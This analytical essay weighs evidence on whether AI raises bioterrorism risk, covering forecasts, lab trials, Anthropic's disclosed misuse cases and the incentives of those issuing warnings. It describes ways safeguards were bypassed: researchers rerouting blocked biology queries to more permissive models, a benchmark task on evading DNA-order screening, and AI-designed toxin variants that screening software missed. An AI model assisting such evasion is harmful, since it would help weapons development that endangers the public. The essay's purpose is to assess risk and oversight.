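*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a model rather than a survey to estimate the risk from lone attackers. In its scenario, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by such an attacker from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 / 0.0085), so the result depends as much on how deadly an epidemic would be as on what AI can do. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians, but all were highly uncertain.

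These estimates are not fully independent. Bridget Williams worked on both surveys. Luca Righetti worked on the 2025 survey and Active Site's trial, and Seth Donoughe worked on the 2025 survey and the Scale AI study. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but it makes agreement between the studies less persuasive.

As with the older bioterrorism forecasts, a few quiet years will not show whether the warnings are right. Even if the risk were 1.5 percent a year, the chance of a decade without such an epidemic would be 86 percent (0.985¹⁰), compared with 97 percent at 0.3 percent a year.

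### Five cases of attempted misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which its models assisted research that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no earlier public disclosure of this kind by a private company.

| Research | What the users wanted from Claude | What the biological filters did |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a mosquito-borne virus so that it spreads better and evades immunity, at a military institute | Help with a grant application | Blocked it, though Claude later edited related papers |
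| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing | Confined the user to the weakest models |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system | A complete grant application, drafted in about an hour | Allowed it, partly because the stated focus was on weakening the virus |
| A collection of animal venoms, for designing new drugs | Help with building it and with design software | Mostly allowed it |
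| Redesigning toxins for a national research program | Design work, and progress reports that kept the toxins' identities vague | Mostly allowed it |

All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Each project had a plausible peaceful use. The company withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders cannot check its suspicions. When it reviewed a month of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions," it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

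The cases are therefore evidence of demand for AI from laboratories linked to governments, some of which apparently already have dangerous viruses. They are not evidence about terrorists or novices. They also lack a comparison group, so it's hard to tell how much difference Claude made. Anthropic thought the help in the bird flu case was mainly clerical. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves a scientist a lot of time, but it doesn't help with the experiments themselves.

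Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls, but says they do not show that Claude is contributing to an imminent threat. It also concludes that the safest way to offer advanced biology models is to verify users, which it already does for some products. That conclusion suits the company, but it is also sensible, because filters cannot identify a toxin researcher's purpose from the text of a request.

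### Do interested and independent parties agree?

Tests of AI's biological knowledge largely support the warnings. Anthropic, Scale AI, SecureBio and the British government's AI institute all found that AI gives strong help with biological questions or plans. The institute does not sell AI or biodefense products, though the government is trying to build up a national biosecurity industry.

The evidence on laboratory skill is less consistent, but the differences do not simply follow financial interests. The most reassuring result comes from a trial that AI companies helped to fund through their industry body. A more worrying result comes from a government, and Anthropic has warned about its own products.

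The claim that current models could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon still depends mainly on developers' own evaluations. Active Site's trial does not refute it, because the models have improved since. But none of the evidence above shows novices using 2026 models to complete that kind of work in a laboratory.

### Are present safeguards enough?

Quite a few scientists think existing measures are sufficient, according to *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (roughly, "The day AI gives birth to biological weapons"), a 2026 article on MIT Technology Review's Japanese site. The low completion rates in Active Site's trial give this view some support, as does the bird flu case, in which Anthropic's filters kept the researcher away from its stronger models.

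But safeguards cannot explain why the novices in the laboratory trial did so badly, because Active Site had switched the filters off. The result suggests that mid-2025 models were not very dangerous in a beginner's hands even without safeguards, though the trial did not test whether the safeguards work.

Other evidence suggests that safeguards were weak at the time. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, which used models from the same period, almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused. Filters have since become stricter on some models, and Anthropic now relies on them more because it thinks that, without them, its best models could significantly help a capable attacker.

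A single company's filters offer limited protection. In the mosquito-borne virus case, Anthropic's filters blocked every request connected with the grant application, and the company banned the accounts in May 2026. But the operator of the service the researchers used returned within days and began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

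## Does the biodefense episode give reason to discount the AI warnings?

Al Mauroni, a former Pentagon analyst, and Peter Bergen both think American officials exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism after 2001. Mauroni sees the same overreaction starting again over AI, while Bergen thinks the danger is real this time.

### Mauroni's argument

In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni starts from Leitenberg's list of five requirements for making a biological weapon: obtaining the right strain of a pathogen, handling it correctly, growing it so that it has the right properties, storing it and producing enough of it, and dispersing it. Mauroni accepts that an AI model without safeguards could help with handling, growing and storing the pathogen, but he thinks that obtaining the strain and dispersing the product would remain big obstacles. He complains that articles about AI-assisted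 bioterrorism always seem to leave these obstacles out.

History is on his side here, since Aum and al Qaeda's first scientist both failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax.

Mauroni also asks who would want to do this, and challenges those giving the warnings to name one terrorist group with such plans. He points out that an angry loner could buy a rifle instead, while a state with a weapons program could use anthrax or plague, which might be harder to trace than an engineered agent. He would rather spend money on intelligence, laboratory security and preparing for natural pandemics than try to regulate AI models.

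One of the articles he is answering, Nabi's *Biodefense Blind Spot* (2026), fits his description fairly well. It calls AI-designed biological weapons an immediate threat based on what AI models and biological design tools have done in tests, and it names no group that is planning an attack.

### Newer evidence on the five steps

In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better on the core tasks than those without it, which seemed to support the skeptics. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, makes the result less reassuring. It examines the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for one task, in which they had to choose the right DNA fragments from a set of 17 and join them into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA.

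The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly because they had asked for the right fragments. But many had also asked for several others and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on work could therefore be as high as 41 percent (12/29) instead of 21 percent (12/56). Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had used the wrong fragments or method.

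The 41 percent is probably a little too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the novices' only obstacle. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The British government's AI Security Institute found that newer models were better at biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). That is harder than picking fragments from a list.

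Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, challenge the skill argument more directly. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue from their laboratory experience that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. Their opinion is informed, but virologists who also knew the work well greatly overestimated how many novices would finish Active Site's tasks.

None of this refutes Mauroni, because it concerns steps he already concedes. His argument is weaker on the two steps he doesn't concede. Someone who can build a virus from synthetic DNA does not need to obtain a strain, so it matters a great deal whether DNA sellers screen their orders. Nabi describes an experiment in which researchers used AI to design 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins. Some screening software missed up to 100 percent of the variants of certain proteins, though updated software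 caught 97 percent. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that major AI companies use, includes a task on evading this screening. Leading models matched or beat human experts on the tests, but few experts took them, so the rankings are rough.

These are tests on a computer, and nobody in them made a weapon, but they show that AI could affect Mauroni's first step as well as the middle three.

Dispersal is a serious obstacle for anthrax, which does not usually spread between people. Mauroni's point about dispersal applies less to a contagious virus, which AI companies worry about most. He quotes two analysts, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who think the companies worry too much about contagious viruses and neglect chemical weapons, non-contagious agents, and attacks by states and organized groups.

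His question about intent is harder to answer. The closest answer is in Bergen's CTC Sentinel article, which describes interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. They said the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and that members of the Islamic State had trained them in person. So some terrorists use AI for more than propaganda, but none of this involved biological weapons.

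### Bergen's argument

Bergen accepts that terrorists produced only crude weapons in the 25 years after September 11, despite the hype. He calls the new danger a "dystopian reality rather than politicized hype" because AI industry leaders, not politicians, are raising the alarm.

This is a poor reason, because the companies could gain from their warnings. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says they were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to influence how governments would control their products. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of unproven threats also draws attention away from present harms, such as the military use of AI. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that such warnings also advertise how powerful the technology is. The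 remedy in the June letter would mostly cost other people money. *America Can't Afford AI Biosecurity Theater* (Marrogi, 2026) complained that the AI companies' push for DNA-screening laws was harming the biotechnology industry.

The contrast with politicians does not fit the history very well either, because experts such as Tara O'Toole and Richard Danzig, a drug company director, were part of the earlier alarm.

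Bergen illustrates the industry's alarm with a sentence about AI outperforming virologists on technical questions. It comes from the June letter, which the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed. Bergen omits the next sentence, in which the signatories call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" (FAI).

He would have done better to cite people who don't sell AI. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. MI5 may gain money and staff from a frightening threat, but it has no AI model to advertise. American officials also have less reason to exaggerate now if they want to please the president. President George W. Bush's White House was a main source of the alarm about bioterrorism after 2001, whereas President Donald Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity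 as a "HOAX," according to ABC News.

Bergen also cites better evidence than his remark about industry leaders. In a study by the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, testers asked 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave what the testers considered "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning an attack.

He also notes that terrorists are often well educated. In a study of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, more than half had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. The most common subject was engineering, which provides little of the knowledge needed to grow a virus. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions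 and judge the answers. Yazid Sufaat, who worked on anthrax for al Qaeda with only a bachelor's degree, is a more realistic example of a dangerous user than someone who has never been in a laboratory.

### Do the leaders believe their own warnings?

Many critics suspect the companies of bad faith as well as poor judgment. Alexander (2026) gives a strong reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Dario Amodei was already discussing the risk that AI could destroy humanity. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 10 percent or more.

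This is good evidence that at least some of the leaders are sincere. It is weaker evidence that they are sincere about biological weapons, because the survey and Amodei's early warnings were about AI destroying or disempowering humanity in general. Sincere people can also be wrong, as Dark Winter's designers probably were about how fast smallpox would spread.

### How the two cases compare

| | Biodefense after 2001 | AI and biological weapons now |
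|---|---|---|
| Known plots | A few failed attempts, with scenarios such as Dark Winter filling the gap | No known plot that relies on AI, with tests and demonstrations filling the gap |
| Advisers with a stake | Danzig, a director of a company that sold an anthrax drug | AI executives with shares in defense startups, and evaluators with money from AI companies |
| Main buyer or regulator | The US government, often the only customer | Governments, as likely customers for defenses and as regulators of AI |
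| What the companies sell | Remedies | A possible source of the danger, and increasingly the remedies too |
| Direct tests of the danger | Very limited, because the danger depended on what unknown groups could do | Possible for AI models, though not for anyone's intentions |

People have presented the two dangers in strikingly similar ways. William Cohen used a bag of sugar to represent anthrax. In early 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, brought a White House briefing a container of a dozen easily available ingredients that Anthropic's Claude had recommended for starting a pandemic. Hiebert concluded in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What’s the Real Risk?* that anyone with an internet connection could now conceivably create a weapon of mass destruction. But the container didn't show whether anyone could turn the ingredients into a weapon, just as Cohen's sugar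 didn't show whether anyone could make and spread anthrax.

Anthropic's five misuse cases are better evidence than a demonstration because they involved real users. However, the company was unsure what those users intended, which is partly why it withheld their names, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

The most important difference is that an AI company sells the possible hazard, so it also has a reason to be reassuring, which a vaccine seller such as Emergent did not have. Reflection, which makes the Beam model, ran a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus. It concluded that neither Beam nor Kimi K3, a Chinese model, gave material help (*Beam Model Technical Report*). But the trial was meant to test whether Beam helped more than Kimi K3, and the company acknowledged that the results were not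 statistically significant and included an outlier. This is weak evidence, and someone who distrusts alarming claims from companies with a financial interest should distrust this reassuring claim for the same reason.

Companies also sometimes publish things that embarrass them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month lapse in its safeguards, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. Such an admission is easier to believe than a company's claim to be careful, because Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent it.

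### How much should a speaker's interest count?

It is a fallacy to reject a claim just because of who makes it, but the speaker's motives still matter. *Argument content and argument source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) uses Bayesian probability to weigh both the argument and the reliability of its source. On this approach, a warning is strong evidence of danger if the speaker would be much more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it is not.

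The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible dangers are real, so before any warning, a listener should give each one a 10 percent chance of being real. An adviser would warn about 95 of the real ones. If she has nothing to gain, she might also raise false alarms about 90 of the other 900. Her warnings would then be right 95 times out of 185, or about 51 percent of the time.

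Now suppose that she owns shares in a company that sells the remedy, and that she raises a false alarm in 60 percent of the cases where there is no danger. She gives 540 mistaken warnings along with the 95 correct ones, so only about 15 percent of her 635 warnings are correct.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Chance the danger is real after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
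| No interest | 95% | 10% | 51% |
| Gains from alarm | 95% | 60% | 15% |
| Always equally likely to warn | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| Loses from alarm | 40% | 2% | 69% |

The adviser's shares make her warning much weaker evidence, but it still raises the probability of danger from 10 to 15 percent. The warning would be worthless only if she were equally likely to give it whether or not there was a danger. It would count against the danger only if she were more likely to give it when there was none, which would be very odd. Danzig's seat on the board was therefore a reason to give his warnings less weight, but not a reason to think resistant anthrax less likely than it seemed before he spoke.

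The last row represents a company that would suffer from its own warning. It stays silent about most real dangers but almost never raises a false alarm, so its warnings are the most informative. A developer that restricts its own product because of a biological risk is closer to this row, while one that gives a speech about what a rival's model might do is closer to the second row. It would therefore be a mistake to discount all AI companies' warnings by the same amount.

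Adding more advisers helps less than one might expect. Three advisers who each raise false alarms 60 percent of the time would together bring the chance to about 31 percent, but only if they reached their judgments independently. If they all rely on the same virology test, their agreement adds very little.

A good test can change the listener's estimate much more. Suppose the listener has heard only the adviser with shares, and puts the chance that the danger is real at 15 percent. An outside laboratory then runs a test that comes out positive 80 percent of the time if the danger is real and 5 percent of the time if it isn't. A positive result would raise the chance to about 74 percent and a negative one would lower it to about 4 percent, so the adviser's motives would hardly matter after the test.

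Nobody knows how often AI companies raise false alarms about biological weapons. The biodefense episode is a good reason to assume that confident predictions of an attack are wrong fairly often, since neither Bill Frist's nor the Graham-Talent commission's came true. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a measured result, such as the finding that novices who used AI were more accurate on computer tasks.

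*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) discusses how people judge a message by its source and also judge the source by its message. Frist's failed prediction should lower trust in his other predictions, but it should lower trust in an AI researcher's predictions only to the extent that the researcher relies on the same kind of reasoning, such as inferring what terrorists can do from what they might want.

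### Checks that would have helped

Four practices would have made the earlier warnings easier to judge. AI developers and governments now follow all of them to some extent, but none consistently.

With disclosure at the time of advice, the officials Danzig advised would have known about his directorship. OpenAI came close to this when it disclosed its investment in Red Queen Bio and its executives' stakes in the company, but the June letter to Congress left out Sam Altman's stake.

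A company that sells shares to the public has a stricter duty to disclose risks. The State of AI, a commentary site, pointed out that Anthropic had risked little by issuing warnings, whereas a company can be held legally liable for what it says about risks in a prospectus. But lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so a prospectus is a better guide to which risks a company knows about than to which are likely.

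The Graham-Talent forecast had a date, but it was hard to test because it depended on whether governments acted urgently. The people who predicted the results of Active Site's trial have since made forecasts that should be much easier to check. Their median forecast is that 7 percent of the novices with AI will complete the core tasks if someone repeats the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11 percent in a 2030 trial (Parry and colleagues). A result of 25 percent would show that they had badly underestimated AI.

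AI executives are usually less precise. According to Nabi, Amodei predicted in 2023 that within two to three years AI could offer step-by-step instructions for designing lethal pathogens. That period has ended, but whether the prediction came true depends on what counts as "designing" and whether the instructions have to work.

The FDA was a good example of outside testing in the biodefense episode, because it could block VaxGen's vaccine trial whether or not the company agreed. The United States has no equivalent for AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, tests models for biological and other risks before release, but only under voluntary agreements with developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Nabi reports that the administration had also proposed cutting the center's budget by 35 percent for fiscal 2026.

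In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets developers submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. It assigns the reviews to the Treasury and two cybersecurity agencies (Roll Call, 2026), so it adds little protection against biological risks. The order also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement," as quoted in NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

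Private testers often depend on money from the companies they test, as Tech Policy Press notes. The European Union's code of practice for AI requires independent assessments in some circumstances. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, supports them "where appropriate," which leaves much of the decision to the developers. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a stricter system that would require large developers to test for biological risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the power to act on them. This system would come closer to the FDA's role, but it would require a law.

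Project BioShield formally separated threat assessment from purchasing by giving the two jobs to different departments, but officials who wanted to buy less anthrax vaccine still met resistance from Emergent and Congress. A separate assessment is useful only if a lower estimate of the threat can lead to a smaller order.

AI developers mostly combine these jobs. In its early 2026 risk report, Anthropic described how someone might misuse its models to make a weapon, assessed what the models could do, listed its own safeguards and judged the remaining risk. OpenAI rates the danger of its own models and invests in companies that sell defenses.

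Britain divides these roles more. MI5 tracks potential attackers, the AI Security Institute tests the models, and the Cabinet Office announced the public money for the new biosecurity laboratory. But all three belong to a government that wants to lead the world in this industry, and the laboratory is too new for anyone to know whether a reassuring assessment from MI5 or the institute would reduce its funding.
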